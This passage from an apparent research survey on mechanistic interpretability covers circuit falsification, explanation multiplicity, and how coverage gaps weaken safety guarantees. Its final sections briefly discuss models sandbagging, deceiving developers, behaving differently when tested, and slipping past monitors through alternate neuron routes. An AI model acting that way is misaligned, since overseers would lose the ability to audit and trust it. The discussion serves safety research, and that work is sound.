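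The circuit, with its 110 connections, doesn't match the model on the new prompts. This limits the circuit's scope but doesn't refute it, because Wang and colleagues had specified their templates and set such passages aside two years before the retest. Most of the heads kept their roles, so the claims about what each head does apply more widely than anyone had shown. However, people who remember only the three steps and take them as a general account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects believe something false.

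### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

The same defense doesn't work against *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, which used the original kind of sentence. It paired each of 1,000 test sentences with each of 1,000 replacement sentences, for a million pairs. For each pair, it ran the circuit on the test sentence and set the activity of everything outside the circuit to what the replacement sentence produced. It then measured how much the circuit's next-word probabilities differed from the model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. The divergence averaged 5.15 and was 14.64 in the worst case.

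The worst case was the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany" by a clear margin. The circuit's top three predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name that appears only in the replacement sentence.

If nothing outside the circuit mattered, no replacement there could change the answer. This would be true even of replacements from a single unrelated sentence, which can introduce a stray name, unlike the averages over many sentences with the same template that Wang and colleagues used. The three-step algorithm also gives no role to places or objects, so differences in these between the two sentences shouldn't matter. When *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* repeated the test with the same place and object in both, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the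 average. In such cases the model gave the right name, while the circuit confidently repeated the subject or took a name from the replacement sentence.

These results falsify the claim that the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's behavior on its own task, because the sentences are within the stated scope and the explanation makes a definite prediction about them.

Researchers could still try to narrow the scope by excluding romantic objects, since many of the worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace. But the test sentences use only eight objects, so excluding these two would remove about a quarter of the test sentences. Like excluding only 4 + 6, it would also remove some failures that people noticed and leave others, since a basketball appears in four of the ten worst pairs.

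*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* suggests, more usefully, that parts of the model outside the circuit are usually inactive but become active when a romantic object appears. Researchers could look for those parts and check whether adding them to the circuit removes the failures. Lakatos would prefer this response because it would explain the exceptions rather than just list them.

Some circuits survive this kind of test. Another circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. In its ten worst cases, its top answer always matched the model's. The circuit diverged most from the model when few later years remained in the century, which one could have predicted from how the test works.

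Researchers can promise a match on a stated share of sentences instead of all of them. The paper calculates how many random samples this takes. If researchers test 1,736 independent cases and set the limit at the divergence that 99.5 percent of them don't exceed, they can be 99 percent confident that at least 99 percent of all such cases stay within that limit. This allows for some failures without requiring researchers to choose exclusions afterwards, but it doesn't show which sentences fail.

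### Simplified models on new kinds of input

The indirect object circuit at least came with a list of templates, but many explanations have no stated scope. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined the common practice of simplifying a network's internal activity and then studying the simplified version. They trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Then they simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, by reducing them to a few dimensions or sorting them into clusters.

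With only four dimensions, the simplified model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Another simplification, which made each position attend to a single earlier bracket, matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

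The simplified models therefore underestimated the original in some cases and overestimated it in others, so a safety margin could not correct the error. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger models, trained to complete Java code, on deeper nesting and other programming languages. The gaps were larger where the model had to use one feature of the text precisely, as in matching brackets, than where many local clues helped.

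A simplified model makes a prediction for every input, so its mistakes on new inputs falsify it. If researchers derived the model from 1,000 training examples and say they meant it only for similar data, those mistakes would limit its scope without refuting it. But people study simplified models largely to anticipate what a network will do in unfamiliar situations.

Restricting an explanation to familiar data can also make it indistinguishable from a rival explanation, even when the difference between them is what matters. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but may not be if it responds to males. Both readings make identical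 predictions on the training data, so the claim "this neuron detects doctors" can never be wrong if it is limited to that data, but it can no longer be used to determine whether the model is biased. Lee and colleagues therefore require interpretability claims to be falsifiable and to hold on new kinds of data.

### Flexible translations

Researchers can also protect an explanation without changing its scope, by adjusting how they translate between the network's activity and the explanation's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task will pass every interchange intervention on any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information in the input.

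They then tried flexible translations on the indirect object task. The algorithm they tested tracks which of the two names comes first in the second half of the sentence and outputs the other. It passed 100 percent of the swaps on untrained language models with random weights. Two small trained models that can't do the task also fitted the algorithm, although less well than before training.

An explanation that fits an untrained model as well as a trained one rules nothing out, so in Popper's terms it has no content. The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn such a translation from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, but in these experiments the learned translation did work on test sentences outside the training set. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the fit was near perfect only once the model had finished training. Requiring a simple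 translation makes failure possible again, but nobody has a principled way to decide how simple it must be, since some networks may store information in nonlinear ways. Researchers should therefore settle on both the translation and the scope before the test.

### A price for silence

Fixing everything in advance isn't always practical, because researchers learn where an explanation works by testing it. An alternative is to let them narrow the scope afterwards but charge them for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definitions suggest one way to do so. They define accuracy as the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, and their score for how hard an explanation is to vary is

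log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose an explanation spreads its probability evenly over the outputs it permits. If it permits m outputs for an input, and the network produces one of them, the log loss on that input is log₂ m bits. The loss is zero if the explanation permits only the correct output. If it makes no prediction about the addition network's output, the loss is log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits. If the network produces an output that the explanation rules out, the loss is infinite, because the explanation gave that output a probability of zero.

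| Explanation of the addition network | Coverage | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum (A) | 100% | 9 | infinite |
| The sum, but silent about 4 + 6 | 99% | 8 | infinite |
| The sum, but silent when it is ten or more (B) | 55% | 0 | 191 bits |
| The sum, or the sum minus ten when it is ten or more (C) | 55% | 0 | 45 bits |
| The sum, but silent when it is ten | 91% | 0 | 38 bits |
| The sum, but 0 when it is ten | 100% | 0 | 0 bits |

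The complexity term penalizes long lists of exceptions. Listing nine pairs of digits takes more words than writing "when the sum is ten", even though both exclude the same inputs.

An infinite penalty for a single error is hard to justify if researchers never claimed certainty. Suppose they give each definite prediction a probability of 99 percent and spread the remaining 1 percent over the other 18 outputs. A's total penalty is then about 99 bits and B's is about 192, so A does better despite its nine errors. This is reasonable for someone who wants to guess the network's output, but not for someone whose safety argument fails if a single prediction is wrong. The penalty for making no prediction therefore depends on how much harm an error would do, and researchers should set it before they compare explanations.

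### Strength and faithfulness

Pîslar and colleagues report two numbers, faithfulness and strength, instead of setting a fixed trade-off between them. Strength is the share of inputs that they don't assign to the trivial model.

To decide which inputs each hypothesis should cover, they try swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs and record whether the hypothesis passes both, one or neither. For each hypothesis, they collect the inputs with the best records until adding another would lower the average faithfulness below a chosen level. They assign the largest group to its hypothesis, then repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

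Their logic task has 64 inputs. Each is a formula that joins two true-or-false values with AND or OR, with an optional NOT before each value and before the whole formula. At perfect faithfulness, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs. The best combination covered 88 percent, also at perfect faithfulness, and drew on two ways of solving the problem. One evaluates the formula inside the brackets first, and the other begins by moving the outer NOT inside.

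A gap in strength is less serious than a gap in coverage. On the remaining 12 percent of inputs, the trivial model still predicts the output correctly and leaves out only the steps, whereas explanation B doesn't predict the output for the larger sums. Low strength would matter little to someone who trusted the output predictions and needed only those, but a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether a model gives good answers for the wrong reasons.

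The procedure narrows the scope after the results are known by looking for inputs on which a hypothesis passes, and some such inputs will always exist. If a coin toss decided whether each pair of the 64 inputs agreed, the largest group in which every pair agrees would usually contain eight or nine inputs, so a hypothesis that passes on only eight deserves no credit. Groups of 32 or more are far larger than chance would produce, so the hypotheses do describe something real.

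### Scope rules that new inputs can test

With 64 inputs, Pîslar and colleagues could check every pair. For language models, a scope that researchers find by searching a sample also has to work on other inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide the sample into a group in which nearly all pairs (at least 98 percent) pass the swaps and a remainder. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and check whether the explanation holds on the inputs it assigns to the first group.

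In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model identifies the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the answer from there. Only 24 percent of pairs passed the swaps in both directions, but the hypothesis worked well when the answer was in one of the first three statements or the last, and badly when it was in one of the middle six.

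| How the classifier decides | Successful swaps among accepted inputs | Pairs that pass in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| By the statement's position | 90% | 81% |
| By features inside the model | 98% | 97% |

A safety argument can use a scope like "one of the first three statements or the last" because anyone can apply it to a new prompt, and new prompts can show that it is wrong. The original hypothesis, that the model always looks up the answer by position, is still false. The narrower hypothesis is a new explanation that researchers found using the failures, and the evidence for it comes from inputs they did not use to find it.

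The failures can also show how to improve the hypothesis. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form "(p and q) or r", and found a location that seemed to hold the final answer on about 78 percent of swaps. In most of the inputs where this worked, "p and q" was false, so the answer was r. This suggested that the location holds only r. They then added "p and q" as a separate step, repeated the analysis, and recovered the full sequence of steps the model uses.

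A third experiment shows that an explanation with a narrow scope can pass its tests and still explain very little. The hypothesis was that a certain part of Llama 3.1 8B's activity holds the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3 percent of swaps of this activity between cities succeeded overall, but about 98 percent succeeded between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a part with no information about language would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the part they tested distinguishes a few large groups of cities and does not represent language in general.

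Their method also analyzes only inputs that the model answers correctly, to separate failures of the explanation from failures of the model. They announce this restriction in advance and apply it consistently, so it isn't an attempt to rescue the explanation from failed predictions. But it means the explanation doesn't cover inputs that the model gets wrong, and the classifier can't be relied on to recognize those inputs because it saw none in training.

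## Whether explanations that agree on tested inputs agree elsewhere

Even when researchers fix an explanation's scope in advance, other explanations may pass the same tests but predict different behavior on other inputs. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Several groups have asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense.

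### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A full explanation must identify the simpler logic gates that the network combines and the neurons that compute them.

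Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two orders:

- Circuit first: find a part of the network that reproduces the behavior by itself, then work out what each neuron in it computes.
- Algorithm first: propose an algorithm, then use interchange interventions to look for places in the network that hold its intermediate results.

Méloux and colleagues found more than one explanation both when they started from circuits and when they started from algorithms. When they ran every possible circuit as a separate network, 85 computed XOR perfectly. On average, 535.8 assignments of logic gates to neurons fitted each of these circuits, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started from algorithms, they tried only two. Both passed every swap test, and there were 159 ways to match them to places in the network.

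Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

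These counts include many explanations that don't contradict one another. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they involve different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network can compute the same intermediate result in two places, and then both explanations are true of the neurons they describe.

Other pairs of explanations do conflict. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that the bits are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" and accept either. Suppose the first explanation claims that a certain neuron detects "both bits are 1", and the second claims that the same neuron detects "0 then 1". An experimenter can run the network on 1, 0 but replace that neuron's activity with its activity on 1, 1. The output should be 0 if the first explanation is right and 1 if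 the second is.

Both explanations predict the correct output for all four pairs of bits, so no pair can distinguish between them. The XOR study also cannot show how often competing explanations disagree on new inputs, because the only new inputs for XOR are slightly noisy versions of the same four pairs.

### Many circuits for one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a circuit many times and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this for a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew the words from four bands, grouped by how common they were in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran three searches for each of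 these five conditions in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

The circuits looked very different. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections recurred in all three searches within the same band. But several results suggest that the underlying computation was the same:

- A circuit worked about as well on the prompts from another search in its band as on its own.
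- Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own.
- In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered 99 percent or more of the full circuits' performance.
- In the same four models, swapping internal activity between prompts from different bands gave the expected answer at least 94 percent of the time.

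Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has one mechanism and the search returns one of many interchangeable descriptions of it. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and varied only the analyst's choices, such as the search method, the kind of ablation and the measure of success. Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations Mahale tried, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections.

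A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and the layers that contain most of it. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1 percent of the combinations, placed the behavior in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5 percent, placed it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements, they still differed 27.1 percent of the time.

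The circuits also behaved differently. Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on about 60 percent of sentences, hardly more than chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were right about 95 percent of the time. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable.

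Both findings can be true. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples. The circuits were right on about 88 to 96 percent of prompts, and two circuits with that accuracy would agree on 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement figures therefore don't show that the circuits fail on the same inputs. The swaps are stronger evidence for a single mechanism, but they test the model rather than the circuits. A model could use one mechanism while each circuit describes it imperfectly and gets different inputs wrong.

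Mahale's result is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. Just over half of the surviving circuits came from a measure called comprehensiveness, which is usually how much damage removing the circuit does. A circuit can score well on it without working by itself, so many of these circuits were poor candidates for a complete explanation. The study also covers only one model and one task.

Imperfect circuits can mispredict a model's behavior even if they all describe the same mechanism. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits found on rarer words were right on 92.1 percent of prompts with more common words, but circuits found on common words were right on only 71.7 percent of prompts with rarer ones. The model itself was right on at least 92.9 percent of prompts in every word-frequency band, so a common-word circuit would have predicted many failures that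 didn't happen. The rare-word circuits probably did better because they were larger. The pattern did not recur on a second task, which tested grammar.

A lenient test can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In one comparison, this raised a circuit's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

### Groups of neurons that do the same job

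In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested this common kind of demonstration on a smaller scale to find out how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it.

The experiment used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activity with what it was when the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step, such as Simba, over the correct one. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

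Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high after seeing some of the results.

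Two such subsets are compatible, because "changing these four neurons changes the answer" and "changing those four neurons changes the answer" can both be true. The claims conflict only if someone adds that no other neurons matter. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found different faithful circuits for the same task in large language models, including one in which no single connection was indispensable.

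In a separate experiment with questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent. The neurons might have held information about the particular question, or supplied a constant signal that every answer needed. Yavuz tested these two explanations by giving the neurons the values they had on other capital questions. The preference hardly changed, which rules out the first explanation for the questions tested. Neither setting the neurons to zero nor the usual comparison with random neurons could have shown this.

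### Networks that combine rearrangements

Networks that learn group operations show most clearly what can happen when two explanations fit the same behavior. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The group S₅, for example, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the one equivalent to carrying out both. It has one hidden layer, and there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

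Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the operations. According to their account, the network works in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer.
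3. Multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, the trace, is the candidate's score, and it is highest for the correct answer.

In the most closely studied network, scores calculated from two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores. The product matrix could also be read from the hidden layer.

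This account includes as a special case Nanda and colleagues' earlier explanation of modular addition, which used waves and trigonometric identities. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the same steps amount to multiplying rotation matrices, because combining two rotations adds their angles. For addition modulo 113, both descriptions give candidate answer c the score 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where a and b are the inputs and k is a frequency. No experiment could favor either description, because both describe the same computation.

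Stander and colleagues (2024) examined the same kind of network and argued that it tracks cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave object 1 where it is. Its cosets are shifted copies, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 2. On this account, each neuron stays inactive when the correct answer is in a particular coset, and otherwise it can become active and favor candidates outside that coset. Together, the neurons narrow the candidates down to one.

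Both accounts predict the correct answer for all 14,400 inputs, so we cannot use the network's answers to choose between them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, therefore looked more closely at the weights. In every network they examined, each neuron fitted a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and its input weights were constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. Neither of those earlier teams had explained how the neurons work together.

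The missing structure is easiest to see in the representation that these networks learn most often for S₅. Suppose the first rearrangement moves each object to a middle place and the second moves it from there to its final place. The network gives each of the five middle places a number. It has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of an object and a final place, and that neuron compares two numbers:

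- p, the number of the middle place where the first rearrangement puts the object
- q, the number of the middle place from which the second rearrangement fills that final place

If these are the same middle place, the object does end up in that final place, so q − p is 0 and the neuron is inactive. If q is larger than p, the neuron is active and counts against every candidate that puts the object there. Apart from a constant, a candidate's score is minus its total penalty, which is

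penalty = sum over the five objects of max(0, q − p)

The correct answer has a penalty of 0. If the five numbers are all different, every other candidate has a positive penalty.

This formula and the trace predict different scores. Suppose the middle places have the numbers 1 to 5, and a wrong candidate swaps the final places of two objects. Its penalty is 1 if the objects passed through the places numbered 1 and 2, and 4 if they passed through those numbered 1 and 5. The trace is the same in both cases because three objects still end up in the right place. A trained network contains several circuits whose middle places have different numbers, which can partly even out such differences, so the trace can still be a good approximation.

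The new account also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned one representation of S₅ much more often than another with matrices of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common representation and at least 100 for the other.

| Claim in the earlier accounts | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Each neuron uses a single representation (Chughtai and colleagues) | Correct |
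| The hidden layer multiplies matrices (Chughtai and colleagues) | Incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the neurons do this |
| A candidate's score depends only on the trace (Chughtai and colleagues) | A good approximation, but wrong in detail |
| Each neuron's input weights are constant on cosets (Stander and colleagues) | Correct |
| A neuron is inactive when the answer is in its coset (Stander and colleagues) | Correct but incomplete, because it leaves open how active the neuron is otherwise |
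| The network tracks cosets instead of using representations (Stander and colleagues) | Wrong, because it does both |

### What the proofs added

Wu and colleagues then turned the accounts into compact proofs of the kind that Gross and colleagues introduced. They used the new account to build an idealized version of each network. The idealized network is symmetric, so a single run is enough to check it on all inputs. They bounded how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.

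Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. For 45 percent of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to run the network on every input. A proof based on the coset account gave no accuracy guarantee for any network, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from the earlier accounts alone.

A failed proof is weaker evidence against an account than a successful proof is for it. The coset proof had to assume the worst case for everything the coset account leaves unspecified, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Such a bound does not reflect the account's correct claims.

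The new account guaranteed close to 100 percent accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their description. In some, the numbers assigned to the middle places varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some of the object-and-place pairs had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without these differences, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7 percent. Average accuracy measured by brute force was 100 percent across all the networks, so testing their answers would never have shown that nearly half of them differ from the description.

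Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with a series of interventions on their networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results didn't favor it over rival explanations.

### Choosing a test that separates the rivals

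A discriminating experiment is one for which rival explanations predict different results. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, part of a website that grades interpretability claims, recommends stating every rival and naming at least one such experiment whenever the evidence doesn't favor a single explanation. Its main example is a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023, in a four-layer language model made only of attention heads. The circuit helps the model write docstrings, the notes in a Python program that describe a function. A docstring often lists the function's arguments one per line, in the same order as in the function's definition, and the model has to predict the next argument's name.

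The *Case Study* in Mechanistic Validity compares two accounts of a model's behavior. In the first, the model performs variable binding, meaning that it tracks which name belongs to which argument. In the second, it copies arguments by position, so the third argument goes to the third line. According to the paper, the accounts agree on all the tested prompts but would disagree on prompts that put the names in a different order.

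The original study had partly separated them. Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments to the definition so that the correct name was no longer in the matching position. The model still chose the correct name 56 percent of the time, well above chance, which counts against the simplest copying rule. The circuit they found instead finds the last documented name in the definition and outputs the name after it. They also considered a rule that picks from the names the docstring hasn't yet mentioned.

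"Variable binding" could describe either of these last two rules, so researchers need to state the exact rule before they can test it. They could then distinguish all three rules with a single prompt, such as one in which the definition lists width, height, depth and color, and the docstring has already described width and depth.

| Rule | Predicted next name |
|---|---|
| Copy the third argument to the third line | depth |
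| Output the name after the last one documented | color |
| Output the first name not yet documented | height |

The model may also combine rules, in which case its answers would vary with the details of the prompt. Eliminating one rival doesn't establish the other, since both can be false, as explanations A and D were in the digit-addition example. Researchers need to test several kinds of input on which the rivals disagree, and to be prepared for every rival to fail.

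Sometimes nobody can state the rival explanations as rules. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) developed a way to test whether two models work the same way without knowing how either one works. The test creates variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behavior. If the two models share a mechanism, each model's internal activity should be about as similar to the other's as to that of its own variants. The score is 1 if the test can't distinguish the models and 0 if it always can.

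Sun and Toneva built 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using six known methods. Four of the methods sort the list and two count its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect object task, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them. The test could show that two explanations that seem to compete describe the same mechanism. On a language model, however, it requires a starting circuit, because someone has to decide which parts can safely be changed. If that circuit leaves out something important, the changed versions of the model may not share the original mechanism.

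### When a safety argument can do without a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their findings, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts behavior and lets people control it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, built to answer a chosen set of questions, and judges it by how well it answers them. Physicists also work comfortably with two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

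This reply is enough for a safety argument if every remaining rival explanation supports the claim the argument depends on. For example, an explanation in terms of either waves or rotation matrices will do if we only need to know that a network adds numbers modulo 113. Similarly, we can rely on the proof from Wu and colleagues to show that an S₅ network answers correctly without deciding whether "representation" or "coset" better describes what the neurons do.

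*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree without limit on new data. An explanation's usefulness on tested inputs is therefore no reason to choose it over the others when an argument extends to untested inputs. Until an experiment rules out some of these explanations, the argument can rely only on what they all imply.

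Whether a mechanism is unique also matters to anyone who wants to block or monitor a behavior through it. In Yavuz's experiments, one small set of neurons was enough to change the answer. A monitor that covered only that set could miss the same change produced through another set. The developer would have to know every route to the behavior, or at least monitor a point that all the routes pass through.

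The right remedy depends on why there are several explanations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. If the data are too weak to rule out false explanations, researchers can allow only simpler kinds of explanation, such as the linear translations in Sutter and colleagues' work. If the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, restricting explanations to simpler kinds will not reveal them all, and researchers need to intervene on several parts of the network at once.

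Mahale proposes a minimum standard for claims that companies submit to regulators. A company would list every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend, and its claim would count only if a large enough share of those settings led to the same statement. Even the most lenient version requires 80 percent agreement, but the most common statement about GPT-2 small reached 41.1 percent. Meeting the standard would show that other analysts could reproduce the claim, but not that it is true, because every setting on the list could miss the same part of the mechanism.

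## What gaps do to safety claims, and whether harmful behavior falls in them

Barez and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. How much a gap matters depends on whether the guarantee concerns every input, a single mechanism or a rate.

The claim that a model never produces some harmful behavior is false if even one input produces it, so an explanation can establish the claim only by ruling out the behavior for every input. An explanation that covered 99 of the digit-addition network's 100 inputs could not establish that 0 + 0 is the only input that produces 0. Such claims require what Sharkey and colleagues call predicting behavior on arbitrary inputs.

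A partial explanation can be enough to show that a model contains a mechanism for X. Suppose someone finds the step where the addition network replaces a ten with a zero, and shows that the wrong zeros disappear when they ablate it. This establishes that the network contains a mechanism for the error, even if they know nothing about how it adds. A gap elsewhere in the explanation doesn't change that result, but it can undermine a claim that the model contains no mechanism for X, since the mechanism could be in the gap. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than an audit that finds something.

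"The model rarely does X" can survive a gap, but only if the argument allows for a higher rate of harm.

### The price of a gap

Let c be the share of inputs for which an explanation settles whether the model does harm, and suppose it predicts no harm on any of them. Let e be the share of these predictions that are wrong, and h the share of the remaining inputs on which the model does harm. Then

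P(harm) = ce + (1 − c)h

Nobody knows h in advance, but it can't be more than 1, so

P(harm) ≤ ce + (1 − c)

If c is 0.95 and e is 0.001, the bound is 0.00095 + 0.05, or about 5.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the gap. The table shows how the actual rate depends on h.

| Rate of harm on uncovered inputs | Overall rate of harm | Share of the harm that comes from the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the same as on covered inputs) | 0.1% | 5% |
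| 1% | 0.15% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 84% |
| 100% | 5.1% | 98% |

Making the explanation more accurate where it already applies hardly lowers the bound. Halving e lowers it only from 5.10 to 5.05 percent, while halving the gap lowers it to 2.6 percent. A more precise explanation also lowers the bound, because c includes every input on which the explanation determines whether the output is harmful. If an output of 0 from the addition network is harmful for every input except 0 + 0, explanation B gives a bound of 45 percent, while explanation C gives 9 percent, which is the true rate.

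If a mechanistic anomaly detector could recognize every uncovered input, and operators withheld the model's output on all of them, only ce would remain, which is just under 0.1 percent.

Testing uncovered inputs can also lower the bound on harm. If n randomly chosen uncovered inputs produce no harm, we can be 95 percent confident that h, the rate of harm on uncovered inputs, is below about 3/n. Sixty tests without harm would lower the overall bound from 5.1 to about 0.35 percent, and 3,000 would lower it to about 0.1 percent. This works only if the testers can tell which inputs are uncovered and draw them from the same source as real ones, and if the model behaves during testing as it would in use.

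An attacker undermines the second condition. If 1 percent of inputs come from people who know how to trigger harmful behavior, the rate of harmful behavior is at least 1 percent, whatever the rate in tests on ordinary inputs. A model that detects when it is being tested undermines the third condition.

A low rate may not be good enough either. If each input has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output in 1,000 independent inputs is about 63 percent. This is acceptable in an argument that a model rarely gives bad cooking advice, but if a single failure would be catastrophic, the rate has to be close to zero.

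### Why harm might collect in gaps

Developers remove the problems they can find, so the ones that remain are disproportionately those their tools miss. Suppose a model starts with 400 harmful tendencies, and the developers' tools cover 95 percent of them, or 380. The developers remove 95 percent of those 380, leaving 19, while the 20 that the tools don't cover all survive. The model is much safer, with 39 harmful tendencies instead of 400, but the share outside the tools' coverage has risen from 5 percent to just over half. It would be a mistake to judge the uncovered part by the covered part, because developers have already removed most of the harmful tendencies from the covered part.

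Training can leave harmful behavior in place. It can also give a model behaviors that interfere with monitors of its internal activity, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Attackers search for inputs that get past existing checks, and a model that deliberately deceived its developers would have a reason to misbehave only where it expected nobody to notice.

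There are reasons to doubt that harmful behavior concentrates in the gaps in an explanation. An explanation written after training can't have influenced which behaviors the model learned, and many gaps exist only because nobody had the time or tools to look. Harmful plans also require ordinary knowledge and planning, and Nanda guesses that these abilities belong to the clear structure that researchers understand best. Attackers may not know where the gaps are, and the model may lack this information too.

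Taylor and colleagues give some support to both arguments. They note that models deliberately trained to fool auditors may be harder to detect than models that go wrong by accident. A model that reasons about how to deceive might be easier to detect because its reasoning leaves traces, or harder because it can adapt.

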